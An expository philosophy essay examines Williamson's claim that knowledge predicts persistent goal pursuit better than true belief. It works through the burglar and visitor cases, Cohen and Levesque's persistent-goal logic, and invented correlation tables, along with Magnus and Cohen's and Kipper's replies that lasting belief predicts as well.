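# Does knowledge predict persistent goal pursuit better than belief? Williamson's argument, its critics and AI agents

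## Internal states, world-involving states and persistence

Philosophers of mind usually explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. She takes it whether she knows that it will rain or merely thinks so, and many philosophers have therefore given knowledge no separate role in explaining action. Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argued that what a person knows can predict what she will do better than what she believes, even when the belief is true, and that the difference matters most for actions that take a long time and meet with setbacks. A similar question arises for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Does a description of what an agent knows and wants in the world outside it predict its behaviour better than a description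 of its internal workings alone?

Suppose two burglars enter a house at ten in the evening, each truly believing that it contains a diamond. One knows this because she watched the owner bring the stone home. The other got a tip from a man who made the story up, and it happens to be true. Most philosophers since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper would agree that a belief true by this sort of luck is not knowledge. Both burglars want the diamond equally, and neither finds it quickly. Who will still be searching at dawn? The example adapts one of Williamson's, in which a burglar ransacks a house all night although the risk of discovery grows the longer he stays.

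### Factive, narrow and world-involving states

Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, calls an attitude to a proposition factive if, necessarily, one has it only to truths. Knowing, seeing and remembering that something is so are factive, but believing, hoping and fearing are not. He gives the example of a well-informed citizen on the night of Lincoln's assassination who has not yet heard the news. That afternoon the citizen knew that Lincoln was President. He no longer knows it, because Lincoln is dead, but he has noticed no difference and would still reasonably say that he knows it.

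Williamson denies that the citizen's mind stayed the same while the world changed around it. He grants that believing truly that it is raining is only a mixture of a belief and a fact about the weather, just as believing that it is raining while Rome burns is a mixture of a belief and a fact about Rome. But he argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, not a mixture of this kind, and that people can be in different mental states without being able to tell. So on his view the two burglars are in different mental states. On the more usual view they share a belief, and any other difference between them, such as their evidence or luck, is a separate matter.

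A state is narrow if any two possible people whose bodies, including their brains, are physically identical at a given moment must either both be in it or both not be in it, even if their surroundings and pasts differ. Any other state is world-involving, or "broad" in Williamson's terms.

Many more states are world-involving than one might expect. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, imagines a world where tigers never evolved and people live alongside animals that look just like tigers but have a different ancestry and could not breed with them. Elsewhere he calls these animals schmigers. A person in our world says "There are tigers", and his exact duplicate in the other world makes the same sounds. The duplicate must believe that there are schmigers, not tigers, because a belief that there are tigers would be false in his world, and he is no more mistaken about his animals than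 we are about ours. The two people are internally the same but have different beliefs, so believing that there are tigers is a world-involving state.

In that example, the person's state depends on the world through its content, which is what the person believes. In the Lincoln example, it depends on the world through the attitude, since the citizen goes on believing exactly what he believed before but no longer knows it. Factive states nearly always depend on the world through the attitude, with exceptions such as knowing that one is in pain. Many philosophers accept the lesson of the tigers but refuse to extend it to knowledge. Williamson concedes that their position is logically consistent, but he thinks it has no natural motivation.

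### The internal-states rule

All this conflicts with what Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, calls Psychological Internalism, the rule that causal explanations in psychology should cite only internal states of the subject. In Stephen Stich's 1978 version, a psychological theory may appeal only to properties that a person and an exact replica would share.

Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in 1980, starting from the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. He held that mental processes operate on inner representations according to their form, much as a program manipulates symbols regardless of what they stand for. Knowledge requires truth, and truth depends on how a representation relates to the world. Fodor therefore concluded that "there can't be a psychology of knowledge" (quoted in Magnus and Cohen 2003, *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*),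 although he thought one could still hope for a psychology of belief.

Stich put the consequence more bluntly: "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant". The idea is that knowledge can be divided into a belief, the truth of that belief, and some form of justification. On this view, the belief moves the person to act, while its truth depends on the person's surroundings, so a psychologist who has identified the belief can drop the word "knows" and lose nothing. The main motive for the rule is that causes act locally, so whatever moves the burglar's hand must be in the burglar.

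Drayson stresses that the rule concerns method and makes no claim about what mental states are. Read literally, it is also stricter than Stich's remark suggests. It excludes the ordinary belief that there are tigers as well as the knowledge, since the duplicate shares neither. Its defenders therefore need a narrow substitute for belief. Magnus and Cohen describe a popular candidate, a representation in the head that causes behaviour but whose meaning depends on things outside. Williamson complains that nobody has said what it takes for two people who are not exact duplicates to share a narrow content, or for one person to keep the same one for five minutes. The second problem matters more for a dispute about persistence, because a state that explains a whole night's search has to be recognisably the same state at midnight and at four.

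Knowledge can still serve as a predictor. A barometer reading predicts storms without causing them, and a follower of Stich can agree that knowledgeable burglars stay longer while denying that their knowledge, as such, explains why. The burglars in the example also differ internally, since one remembers seeing the owner with the stone and the other remembers a tip. If the first burglar does stay longer, that difference in memory might fully explain why.

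### Movements, actions and outcomes

One thing we might try to predict is bodily movement, such as a hand closing on a drawer handle and pulling. The internalist has a strong case here, because a person's internal state nearly determines what the body does in the next instant, and duplicates placed in matching rooms will move alike.

People rarely ask about behaviour in those terms, though. They ask questions like Williamson's, such as why she flipped the wasp out of the window or why Napoleon invaded Russia, and the wasp and Russia are outside the agent. Actions described by their objects can differ even when the movements match. Williamson's hunter shoots a tiger and his duplicate shoots a schmiger, with the same finger movements on the trigger. The men themselves meant to act under these descriptions, so the observer doesn't impose them. "Searches for the diamond" is a description of the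 same kind. A duplicate whose whole plan had developed around a different stone would open the same drawers but search for a different thing.

Outcomes, such as getting the diamond, depend heavily on the world, so they can favor knowledge over belief as a predictor. If a burglar knows that the diamond is under the floorboards, it is there, but he could believe it and be wrong. Knowledge therefore predicts success better than belief partly because only true things can be known. To see whether knowledge contributes anything more, we have to compare it with true belief, which also guarantees that the diamond is there.

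So the choice of what to predict can settle the argument in advance. Predicting momentary movements favours the internalist, while predicting outcomes favours anyone who includes truth in the description. Persistence falls between the two. A search is directed at an object, but it can continue in a house that holds no diamond, so persistence does not require the searcher to be right. However, the burglar's internal state at ten o'clock does not determine even his movements at dawn, because by then he will have come across empty drawers and a locked cabinet. Any forecast over that period needs information about the house, or a description of the burglar that includes some of it.

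### Persistent goals

To persist, in ordinary speech, is to keep pursuing a goal over time and despite obstacles. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, gave this idea an exact form. They were working on artificial intelligence, and they offered their logic both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Their central notion is the persistent goal. On the definition as Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reproduce it, an agent x has a persistent goal that φ when three conditions hold together. With G for x's choice of the goal and B for "x believes that", they are:

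G ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ [ B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ) comes before any ¬G ]

The first condition is that x has chosen futures in which φ, though false now, comes true later. The second is that x believes φ is false now. The third, the commitment, is that x will not stop choosing such futures until x believes either that φ is true or that φ will always be false. For example, if x is a burglar and φ is "the burglar has the diamond", he may give up once he thinks he has it or thinks he never will.

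Both conditions for dropping a persistent goal are beliefs. If the burglar pockets a glass copy and takes it for the diamond, he stops searching. If the owner moved the diamond to a bank that afternoon, he keeps searching until something convinces him that he will never have it. The logic also makes either belief sufficient for giving up, because it requires that the futures an agent chooses be among those the agent thinks possible. Someone who believes that φ already holds, or never will, sees no possible future in which φ is false now and true later. A persistent goal therefore lasts exactly until the agent forms one of the two beliefs.

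Real burglars are less single-minded. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls such an agent "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment that holds only relative to other beliefs and goals, so a burglar might search only for as long as he thinks the family is away. This adds another change of belief that could make him stop, but it still doesn't cover a burglar who gives up because he is tired. To that extent, the definition fits an ideal agent better than it fits people.

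On the definition, though, whether the burglar still has his goal at four in the morning depends on what he believes at four. Given those beliefs, it makes no difference whether at ten he knew, or merely believed truly, that the house held a diamond. Knowledge at ten is useful only for predicting belief at four. The dispute is therefore about which earlier state best predicts the later belief: knowledge, true belief, belief of a certain firmness, or the burglar's complete internal state. But a burglar can keep believing that the house holds a diamond and still conclude that he will never get it, for instance on finding a safe he cannot open.

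An agent can persist in a goal because of false beliefs, but truth matters again when we ask whether it succeeds. Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem connecting persistence to success, assuming that no agent keeps an unachieved goal forever. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and can do so only when it believes the goal achieved or impossible. If it never comes to believe the goal impossible, it must come to believe it achieved, and if it is never wrong in that belief, the goal has come about. Creel and colleagues report Munindar Singh's objection that the theorem lets a goal come about without the agent acting, and they repair the theory by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. With or without this repair, the step from persistence to success depends on the agent's belief being correct.

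### Plato's version

The idea that knowledge outlasts true opinion is at least as old as Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a, in the translation on Tufts University's Perseus website). Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larisa, one who knows the road and one who has never travelled it but has the right opinion about which way to go. He says the second will be just as good a guide as long as he has that opinion. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more.

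Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose works would run off unless someone fastened them. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" until one fastens them with "causal reasoning". In a more recent translation, which Haslanger set for an MIT course in *Text Analysis Presentation*, one fastens them by giving "an account of the reason why". Once fastened, they become knowledge and stay in place.

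Both sides of the modern dispute can find support in the passage. Socrates says that knowledge lasts and that untied true opinion tends not to. A few lines later he also says that right opinion is no worse than knowledge for action, which is Stich's view if we consider only a single moment. The image also leaves open what keeps an opinion in place. If the rope is the account of the reason why, a convincing but false account might hold a false opinion just as firmly, without ever making it knowledge.

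Williamson argues that a person who knows something is more likely to keep acting on it after setbacks than a person who only has a true belief about it. Magnus and Cohen reply that belief explains the action at least as well in his cases, if the description of the belief includes how well it withstands disappointment. Defenders of the internal-states rule hold that once an agent's internal states are fully described, knowledge adds nothing psychological. Those who extend the world-involving view from knowledge to goals hold that the best way to predict a person or an AI system is by the things in its surroundings that it tracks and pursues.

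## Williamson's argument that knowledge predicts persistence

In Williamson's own version of the burglary, someone has told the burglar that there is a diamond under the bed, and he has no other reason to think the house contains one. In fact the only diamond is in a drawer. So his belief about the bed is false, but the belief he bases on it, that there is a diamond in the house, is true. When he looks under the bed and finds nothing, he will very likely give up both beliefs and leave.

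A burglar who knows that the house contains a diamond is more likely to keep searching, because her belief doesn't depend on a false premise. If she finds nothing under the bed, she rules out that hiding place and searches the drawers.

Williamson starts from the outcome. A burglar has spent the whole night ransacking a house, and we ask which features of the situation when he entered led to that result. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson suggests that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. "He believed it truly" would be a worse answer, because it also fits the man with the bad tip, who would probably have gone home early. Williamson concludes that, in suitable circumstances, someone who enters knowing that there is a diamond is more likely to search all night than someone who enters with a mere true belief. Logins quotes the passage at length in *Persistent burglars and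 knocks on doors* and defends it against several critics.

Both burglars are right about the diamond, so truth alone can't account for the difference in their persistence. The difference arises because searching tests their reasons for believing the diamond is there. The two may behave alike when they first enter the house, before either could have found evidence against those reasons. After a few hours, a burglar who came because of a false story has had time to discover that it is false.

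### The visitor and the fox

Williamson's second case concerns a visitor who is about to knock loudly on your door. You are in but tempted not to answer, and you wonder whether he will take offence. Williamson thinks you would ask yourself whether the visitor knows that you are in, not whether he believes it. If he knows, your silence probably won't change his mind, and he will conclude that you are ignoring him. If he believes it truly without knowing it, he is much more likely to decide that he was mistaken. If he doesn't believe it at all, he is even less likely to be offended.

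Magnus and Cohen break this down into steps. They separate what the visitor believes when he arrives from what he believes after the silence. A visitor who still thinks that you are in will be just as cross whether or not he knows it. The silence by itself should also discourage both kinds of visitor equally, provided that they started out equally confident. (Williamson insists that knowledge is not just a more confident sort of belief.) The difference comes from reflection. Your silence makes the visitor wonder why he thought you were in. If he inferred it from something false, or by a bad piece of reasoning, he may now notice the mistake. If he knows that you are in, his reasoning contains no such mistake to notice. Therefore:

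P(still believes | silence, reflection, knew) > P(still believes | silence, reflection, had mere true belief)

Given some plausible further assumptions, the visitor who knew is also more likely to take offence. Magnus and Cohen accept this, but the difference in likelihood could be tiny. They see no way to tell whether it is large enough to matter without making up implausibly precise probabilities.

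Taking offence is a reaction, not an action, and Logins bases a separate argument on this distinction. He argues that even if we could explain what people do without appealing to knowledge, we would still need it to explain some of their other attitudes, including factive emotions. This may be right, but it makes the door case a less clean test. If someone can be angry that you are ignoring him only when you really are ignoring him, then part of the link with truth comes from how we describe the anger. Predicting whether he kicks the door would avoid this problem.

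Williamson also describes a fox searching the woods for a rabbit, which Magnus and Cohen consider equivalent in structure to the visitor's case. On that reading, a fox that knows the rabbit is in the wood will keep looking after setbacks that would make a fox with a merely true belief give up. Foxes presumably don't review their reasons as a puzzled visitor might, but the argument doesn't require reflection as long as the hunt itself exposes the mistake behind the fox's belief, as when a trail turns out to be old. Williamson wrote in 2022 that young children, non-human animals and perhaps AI robots can know truths, so he doesn't reserve knowledge for agents who examine their own grounds.

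### Where the claim stops

Williamson qualifies the burglar case with the phrase "given suitable background conditions." The two burglars must want the diamond about equally and be about equally brave, and the search must be likely to expose the false premise. Suppose a man believes that a house contains a diamond because he thinks that its owner is a duchess and that all duchesses own diamonds. The owner is really a dentist who inherited one. His belief is true but isn't knowledge, yet an empty drawer gives him no reason to doubt that she is a duchess, so he may well search until dawn. Searching the house would expose only some of the ways in which a true belief can fall short of knowledge.

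The forecast is also based on the burglar's state when he enters. What he believes at four in the morning is a better guide to what he does then, but nobody has that information at ten. Logins stresses this because Williamson asked what it was about the situation at the start that led to the long search, and a state that merely accompanies the search needn't have caused it. Logins compares such a state to his own digestion, which goes on while he walks around his office in the afternoon but doesn't make him walk.

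Misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the burglar who knows about the diamond finds an auction house receipt in the desk and reasonably concludes that the diamond has gone, though the receipt is for a different stone. She no longer believes, and so no longer knows, that the diamond is in the house, and she leaves. A more stubborn burglar would have ignored the receipt. Nagel (2011) concedes in *Knowledge as a mental state* that if we only want to explain exceptional persistence, obstinacy may explain it better than knowledge. She adds that a defender of knowledge can point to cases where we have good reason not to think the person obstinate.

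Williamson doesn't claim to have proved that explanations of action need knowledge, because that would mean ruling out every possible substitute, and he says there are infinitely many. Instead, he gives a method for building counterexamples to proposed substitutes that can be present without knowledge, or absent with it, by altering the story until the mismatch affects what the person does. If the proposed substitute is true belief held for good reasons, the burglar's tip about the bed can come from a friend who has never been wrong before. The burglar then has good reasons for his belief, but the bed is still empty, and he still goes home early. Magnus and Cohen offer a substitute that they think avoids such counterexamples, a true belief that will survive scrutiny.

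### Accuracy, generality and correlation

Drayson describes two measures of prediction that we can use to compare knowledge with its rivals. An explanation is accurate to the extent that the act is likely given the state, so that P(act | state) is high. It is general to the extent that the act is unlikely without the state, so that P(act | no state) is low. Her example is a man with food poisoning. "It was something he ate" is inaccurate, because most of what people eat does them no harm. Blaming the undercooked Poulet à la bretonne is accurate but not general, because undercooked chicken would have made him ill however the cook served it. "His chicken was undercooked" is a better explanation than either. Drayson's rule is that when two explanations are equally accurate, we should prefer the more general one, other things being equal.

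The correlation coefficient puts accuracy and generality into one number. For a state S and an act A, each either present or absent, it is:

r = [P(A | S) − P(A | not S)] × √[ P(S) P(not S) / ( P(A) P(not A) ) ]

The first bracket is the difference the state makes to the probability of the act. The square root adjusts for how common the state and the act are. A result of 1 means the two always go together, 0 means neither helps predict the other, and −1 means each occurs exactly when the other doesn't.

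Williamson wants to show that the act can correlate more closely with knowing than with believing truly. Let K stand for knowing, B′ for mere true belief and U for having no true belief on the matter, either because the person believes something false or because he has no belief. Magnus and Cohen report his sufficient condition as:

P(A | K) − P(A | B′) ≫ P(A | B′) − P(A | U)

Knowledge must raise the probability of the act over mere true belief by much more than mere true belief raises it over no true belief. They shorten this to P(A | K) ≫ P(A | B′), which they describe as the least Williamson has to show.

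How much is "much more"? The formula for r gives an exact answer. If k is the share of people who know, and t is the share who believe truly, including those who know, then the act correlates more closely with knowledge than with true belief exactly when:

[P(A | K) − P(A | B′)] × √[k(1 − k)] > [P(A | B′) − P(A | U)] × √[t(1 − t)]

If k and t are fairly close, the left-hand gap in probability need only be a little larger than the right-hand one. But if half the population believes truly and only one person in a hundred knows, the left-hand gap must be about five times as large. So to tell which is the better predictor, we need to know how many knowers and believers there are, as well as their psychology.

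Even if knowledge clearly correlated better with persistence than belief does, that would be just part of the case that it explains persistence better. Williamson says that correlation is only one explanatory virtue among many. Magnus and Cohen deny that correlation has any straightforward explanatory force, though they grant him that link for the sake of argument.

### One thousand burglars

The figures below are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people enter similar houses, some of which contain a diamond. The table groups them by their state on entering and gives the chance that a person in each group will search all night.

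| State on entering | People | Chance of searching all night | Expected all-night searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that there is a diamond | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Has a mere true belief | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Believes it falsely | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Doesn't believe it | 300 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 366 |

Of the 300 people who know, 80% search all night, compared with 126 (18%) of the other 700. Multiplying the difference, 0.62, by the square root in the formula, 0.95, gives a correlation of 0.59 between knowing and searching all night. Among people with a true belief, including those who know, 60% search all night, compared with 13% of everyone else, and the correlation is 0.49. Among people with any belief, true or false, 51% search all night, compared with 2% of everyone else, and the correlation is 0.47.

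Knowledge therefore predicts all-night searching better than plain belief does in this population, as Williamson would expect. Its advantage is accuracy, since plain belief is the most general predictor: hardly anybody without a belief in the diamond searches all night. But plain belief also covers 400 people who mostly give up, and the accuracy it loses outweighs its advantage in generality.

Suppose the people who believe falsely have a 0.7 chance of searching all night, rather than 0.3. This isn't far-fetched, since they are looking for something that isn't there. Nagel has a small example of the difference this can make. Janet wants to make a call and reaches into her handbag for her phone. If she knows that the phone is there, she finds it and makes her call. If a pickpocket has just taken it, she reaches into the bag in exactly the same way, but then rummages for a while before she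 realises that something is wrong. She searches longer when her belief is false because the phone isn't there to be found. Similarly, a burglar who knows where the diamond is may find it and leave early in the night.

| Predictor | Correlation when false believers have a 0.3 chance | Correlation when they have a 0.7 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| True belief, knowers included | 0.49 | 0.31 |
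| Belief of any kind | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Plain belief is now the best predictor and true belief the worst. The people who know search all night just as often as before, but 140 of the people who believe falsely now search all night too, so a forecaster who looks only for knowledge will miss them.

Williamson's inequality still holds in the changed population, and by a wider margin. Knowing raises the chance of searching all night by 0.5 over mere true belief, while mere true belief raises it by less than 0.01 over having no true belief. But the inequality compares only knowledge with true belief, so it can hold by a wide margin even when ordinary belief, true or false, predicts persistence better than either, as Stich and Fodor favoured.

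True belief also predicts persistence better than knowledge when knowledge is rare. Suppose the chances are the same as in the first table, but only 10 of the 500 people with a true belief know that there is a diamond. The correlation with searching all night is then 0.14 for knowledge and 0.21 for true belief. People who know are as likely to search all night as before, but 10 of them can account for very little of the variation among 1,000 people.

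Williamson claims that knowledge is the better predictor in a significant range of cases, and that we should therefore keep it alongside belief in explaining action. The first table may show such a case. But, as Magnus and Cohen object, the discussion of probabilities shows only that knowledge would be favoured if certain conditions held. Whether real searches meet those conditions depends on empirical facts, such as how common false beliefs are and how stubborn they make people.

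Nagel considers the related worry that true belief without knowledge may be rare, and false belief far more common. This would be so if most ordinary true beliefs that come from looking, remembering or being told amount to knowledge. Nearly everyone with a true belief would then also have knowledge, so the two would predict persistence about equally well. The main comparison would be between knowledge and belief in general, and the result could depend on how stubbornly people with false beliefs persist.

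### Does knowledge have an inner half?

Even if knowledge did predict persistence better than belief, a follower of Fodor could still say that the inner part of the knowledge produces the persistence, and that the rest is just useful information about the surroundings. Williamson tries to block this reply by arguing that knowledge has no inner part of the right kind. A condition is composite if it amounts to a narrow condition plus an environmental one, which depends only on what is outside the agent. Williamson calls any condition that isn't composite "prime", and he argues that knowing is prime.

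We can illustrate the general form of Williamson's argument with a burglar who has heard gossip from both the cook and the gardener that there is a diamond in the house.

- In the cook case, the cook has seen the diamond and the gardener is making his story up. The burglar has forgotten what the gardener said and relies on the cook. He knows that there is a diamond.
- In the gardener case, the gardener has seen it and the cook is making her story up. The burglar has forgotten what the cook said and relies on the gardener. Again he knows.
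- In the mixed case, the burglar is internally just as he was in the cook case, but his surroundings are those of the gardener case. He therefore relies on the cook, who is making it up, and he doesn't know.

If knowing were composite, the burglar would also know in the mixed case. He would satisfy the inner condition because his internal state is the same as in the cook case, where he knows, and the outer condition because his surroundings are the same as in the gardener case, where he also knows. But he doesn't know in the mixed case, so knowing isn't composite. He has only a true belief there, since the house does contain a diamond.

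Magnus and Cohen note that Williamson uses the same form of argument for many other states, including seeing water and believing that tigers growl. Belief matters most here because, if it is prime as well, nobody can prefer it to knowledge on the ground that belief, unlike knowledge, combines an inner condition with an outer one.

Anthony Brueckner objected in 2002 that this doesn't affect some familiar accounts of knowledge, those on which the inner and outer factors are causally related. Magnus and Cohen agree. Suppose that to know is to have a belief that itself came, by a suitable route, from someone who had seen the diamond. In the mixed case the burglar's belief came from the cook, who hadn't seen it, so he fails the outer condition and the account correctly implies that he doesn't know. The mixed case is a problem only for someone who thinks that the two conditions can vary independently.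 Magnus and Cohen argue further that any link that prevents this, causal or not, is enough to escape the argument, and that the same goes for belief. The theories Williamson was targeting split belief into linked factors and don't require the factors to be independent.

The objection seems right, though limited, and Williamson partly anticipated it. He concedes that his argument is ineffective against accounts with linked factors, but replies that such an account helps his opponent only if its inner factor explains well enough, which he doubts. The dispute is then again about prediction, since showing that knowledge is prime doesn't show that it predicts anything better than an inner state does.

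As Drayson explains, Williamson's opponent can also join an inner condition, the complete physical state of the burglar, to an outer one, the complete physical state of everything else. If the physical facts fix all the others, this combined description guarantees that the burglar knows about the diamond, so it should predict his search at least as accurately as "he knows" does.

Williamson answers that such a description is far less general. It would include the neurons that control the burglar's eye movements and, in Drayson's example, the way the diamond bends light. The burglar would have searched all night even if these details had been slightly different. This lack of generality greatly lowers the correlation. If a description fits just one of the 1,000 people in the first table and guarantees that he searches all night, its correlation with searching all night is only about 0.04, because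 about 365 other people also search all night without fitting it.

This rules out the complete description, but a short, well-chosen description of the burglar's internal state might be both accurate and general. Drayson similarly argues that the burglar case shows that belief and truth are the wrong factors, but not that all other factors would fail.

### What people go by

Williamson often argues from the question we would naturally ask. For example, he has you wonder whether the visitor *knows* that you are in. Magnus and Cohen report another of his cases, in which a celebrity commits a murder in front of several people and then tracks down the witnesses to avoid conviction. She wants to kill those who know that she did it. Williamson suggests that she might not bother with people who merely have a true belief that she did, because their evidence would collapse under cross-examination.

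Some evidence suggests that animals also predict behavior by tracking something like knowledge. In his 2022 retrospective, Williamson describes two experiments by Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) with rhesus macaques. The monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while the person's view was blocked, either the fruit came out of its box and went straight back in, or the box merely opened and closed. When only the box had moved, the monkeys looked longer if the person then reached for the wrong box, which suggests that they had expected her to choose correctly. When the fruit itself had moved, they showed no such surprise. In both cases the person would presumably have gone on believing, truly, that the fruit was where she had last seen it. Williamson concludes that the monkeys were tracking what she knew. The experimenters preferred to say that the monkeys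 attribute only a relation of "awareness".

Nagel makes a similar case from child development. In a 1986 study by Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner, one child saw what was in a box and left the room, and another child watched someone change the contents. At age three, 39% of the children who stayed could say whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, but only 6% could say what the absent child would wrongly expect to find there. At five, the figures were 88% and 76%. Nagel infers that we don't work out what people know by first working out what they believe. Rose, in *Belief is Prior to Knowledge*, replies that false belief is too hard a test of whether children understand belief. He cites work by Wellman and Liu in which children first understand that two people can hold conflicting beliefs, and only later that someone may not know a truth. Mandarin-speaking children show the opposite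 order, which Rose attributes partly to their parents talking more about knowing. The evidence on which concept comes first is mixed.

Even if Nagel is right about children and Williamson about monkeys, it wouldn't follow that knowledge is the more accurate predictor, because people may rely on a sign that is easy to use. Williamson's own explanation of why we attribute knowledge so readily is partly that we share other people's surroundings. We can often see whether someone has a clear view of the fruit, but it is much harder to tell what is going on inside her. That is a good reason to use knowledge as a first guess, but a more laborious method could still be more accurate.

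Nagel offers a comparison from physics. People naturally see a moving object as driven by an impetus, a force inside it. This helps us deal with moving things, but the physics isn't quite right. Our habits of predicting each other might be useful and inaccurate in the same way. Williamson accepts that the importance of knowledge in everyday mind-reading doesn't by itself show that a more scientific theory must give it the same place, although he thinks the efficiency of the distinction counts in its favour. To find out which state predicts best, we would have to record what people knew and believed at the start and then see how long they kept going. Even if everyone naturally forecast by asking "does he know?", they would miss 126 of the 366 all-night searchers among the first thousand burglars and 206 of the 446 among the second thousand.

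## The reply that lasting belief predicts as well

Williamson argues that knowledge predicts a long search because a belief that rests on a mistake tends to collapse when the search exposes the mistake. We could accept this and still ask why we should predict from knowledge rather than from whether the belief will last. A burglar keeps searching as long as his belief lasts, whatever he knew when he started. Magnus and Cohen base their reply to Williamson on this point. Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, goes further and explains the burglar's whole night by his beliefs alone, whether or not they are true.

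### Before and after the unanswered knock

Magnus and Cohen develop their reply through the visitor at your door. Let K₀ mean that he knows on arrival that you are in, and B′₀ that he has a mere true belief. N means that nobody answers, and A that he takes offence. K₁ and B′₁ are the same two states a little later, after the silence. In this notation, their point that a visitor who still believes will be equally cross in either state becomes:

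P(A | K₁) = P(A | B′₁)

So if knowing on arrival makes him more likely to take offence, it must do so by affecting what he believes later. To reach their conclusion that the visitor who knew is more likely to take offence, Magnus and Cohen suppose that he is sure to think over his reasons when nobody answers, and that his state on arrival influences his anger only through his later belief. These assumptions also fix how much more likely he is to do so:

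P(A | N, K₀) − P(A | N, B′₀) = [P(A | still believes) − P(A | has given up)] × [P(still believes | N, K₀) − P(still believes | N, B′₀)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a visitor who still believes takes offence with probability 0.8, and one who has given up the belief does so with probability 0.1. If 90% of those who knew still believe after the silence, and 50% of those with a mere true belief do, the chance of offence is 0.73 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. The gap of 0.28 is the difference that still believing makes to the chance of offence (0.7) times the difference between the groups in how many still believe (0.4). If the two groups were equally likely to keep believing, the gap would be zero.

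Once we learn that the visitor still believes that you are in, learning that he knew it on arrival doesn't improve our forecast, so his later belief screens off his earlier knowledge. This follows from the assumption that his state of mind on arrival affects his anger only through his later belief. A defender of Williamson who rejects the conclusion therefore has to name another way that state could affect his anger. For persistence, it is hard to think of one that doesn't involve the agent's confidence, desires or plans.

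### True belief that will survive scrutiny

Magnus and Cohen claim that true belief that will survive scrutiny explains as much as knowledge does. A visitor arrives with such a belief if he correctly believes that you are in, for reasons that will hold up when he examines them. Williamson's cases separate knowledge from true belief in general, but they rely on visitors and burglars whose reasons fail when examined, and whose beliefs are therefore not of this kind.

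If true belief that survives scrutiny were the same thing as knowledge, the reply would offer no alternative to it. Magnus and Cohen answer that Williamson can't claim they are the same, because he denies that anyone can analyse knowledge as belief plus further conditions. The man who mistakes the owner for a duchess shows the difference, since his true belief that there is a diamond will survive the night's scrutiny, but he doesn't know that there is one.

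Magnus and Cohen extend the reply to the fox in the wood and to the celebrity who hunts down the witnesses to her crime. The celebrity has reason to fear anyone whose testimony will hold up in court. A witness who believes persistently enough to convince a jury is as dangerous to her as one who knows, so she gains nothing by finding out which kind she faces.

Magnus and Cohen then suggest that lasting belief might even predict better than knowledge. As Williamson says, someone can know a thing and later cease to know it. The visitor may know on arrival that you are in, then forget, or think it over and wrongly conclude that you have gone out. He then goes away in good humour, although he knew. Magnus and Cohen don't regard this as fatal, because Williamson can switch to knowledge that will survive scrutiny, but they see no reason to prefer that to belief that will survive scrutiny. Since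 knowledge can be lost, a theory that uses it to explain long actions also needs an account of when it lasts, so Williamson can't complain that only his opponents need an extra theory of persistence.

The phrase "will survive" describes the visitor's present state by what happens to it later, which can make the explanation look rigged. Magnus and Cohen give two answers. The first is that the belief survives scrutiny before the visitor gets angry, so the explanation still cites something earlier than what it explains. They think an account that includes what happens between the knock and the anger is more complete than one that stops at the knock. The second is that whatever will make the belief last is already present when the visitor knocks, and "will survive scrutiny" is only a placeholder for it until someone works out a theory of how beliefs persist.

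If we may cite what happens after the knock, lasting belief is clearly a good explanation of the anger. But you can't use it to predict his reaction while you stand in the hall wondering whether to open the door. For that you need factors that are already present, and Magnus and Cohen leave it to a later theory to identify them.

Williamson has a more general reason to distrust descriptions like theirs. In his retrospective, he recalls that he came to see conditions added to belief by hand as a sign that a research programme is running down. He was writing about attempts to define when two things look alike, but the complaint fits "true belief that will survive scrutiny" rather well. It fits less well if we drop the truth requirement, which has no bearing on how long anyone searches, because lasting belief is no stranger a category than lasting habit.

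### Belief held all night

Kipper compares the burglar's knowledge on entering with a belief that there is a diamond in the house, held on entering and kept "the whole night through". As Logins reports the argument, Kipper accepts for this purpose that a high correlation coefficient indicates a good explanation. He finds that this continuous belief correlates with the all-night search better than knowledge on entering does, and better than continuous knowledge, which the burglar has on entering and keeps until dawn.

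The comparison between lasting belief and continuous knowledge matters more, since a state that lasts all night obviously has an advantage over one that may end at eleven. Anyone who knows all night also believes all night, so the two predictors differ only over people who keep the belief without knowing throughout. This can happen in many ways. For example, the cook may steal the diamond at two in the morning, making the burglar's belief false while he goes on opening drawers upstairs, or the burglar may never have known at all. Kipper argues that such a person is much more likely to continue than someone who has given up the belief. If so, a forecaster who predicts persistence only for people who know all night will miss him.

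The 1,000 invented burglars show how large the effect can be. Suppose that every believer searches all night exactly when his belief survives. In the first version of the example, 240 people who knew, 60 with a mere true belief and 60 with a false belief searched all night, so 360 people had a lasting belief. Of the other 640, only 6 searched all night, and they had never believed in the diamond. The difference in the chance of searching between people with and without a lasting belief is therefore 0.99. The correlation is also 0.99, because lasting believers and searchers are almost equally common.

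The table adds the two all-night states to the figures for knowledge and belief on entering. The figure for continuous knowledge is based on the assumption that everyone who enters knowing and keeps the belief also keeps the knowledge. This favours knowledge, because any thefts during the night would lower the figure.

| Predictor | Correlation when false believers have a 0.3 chance of searching all night | Correlation when they have a 0.7 chance |
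|---|---|---|
| Knowledge on entering | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Belief of any kind on entering | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge held all night | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Belief held all night | 0.99 | 0.99 |

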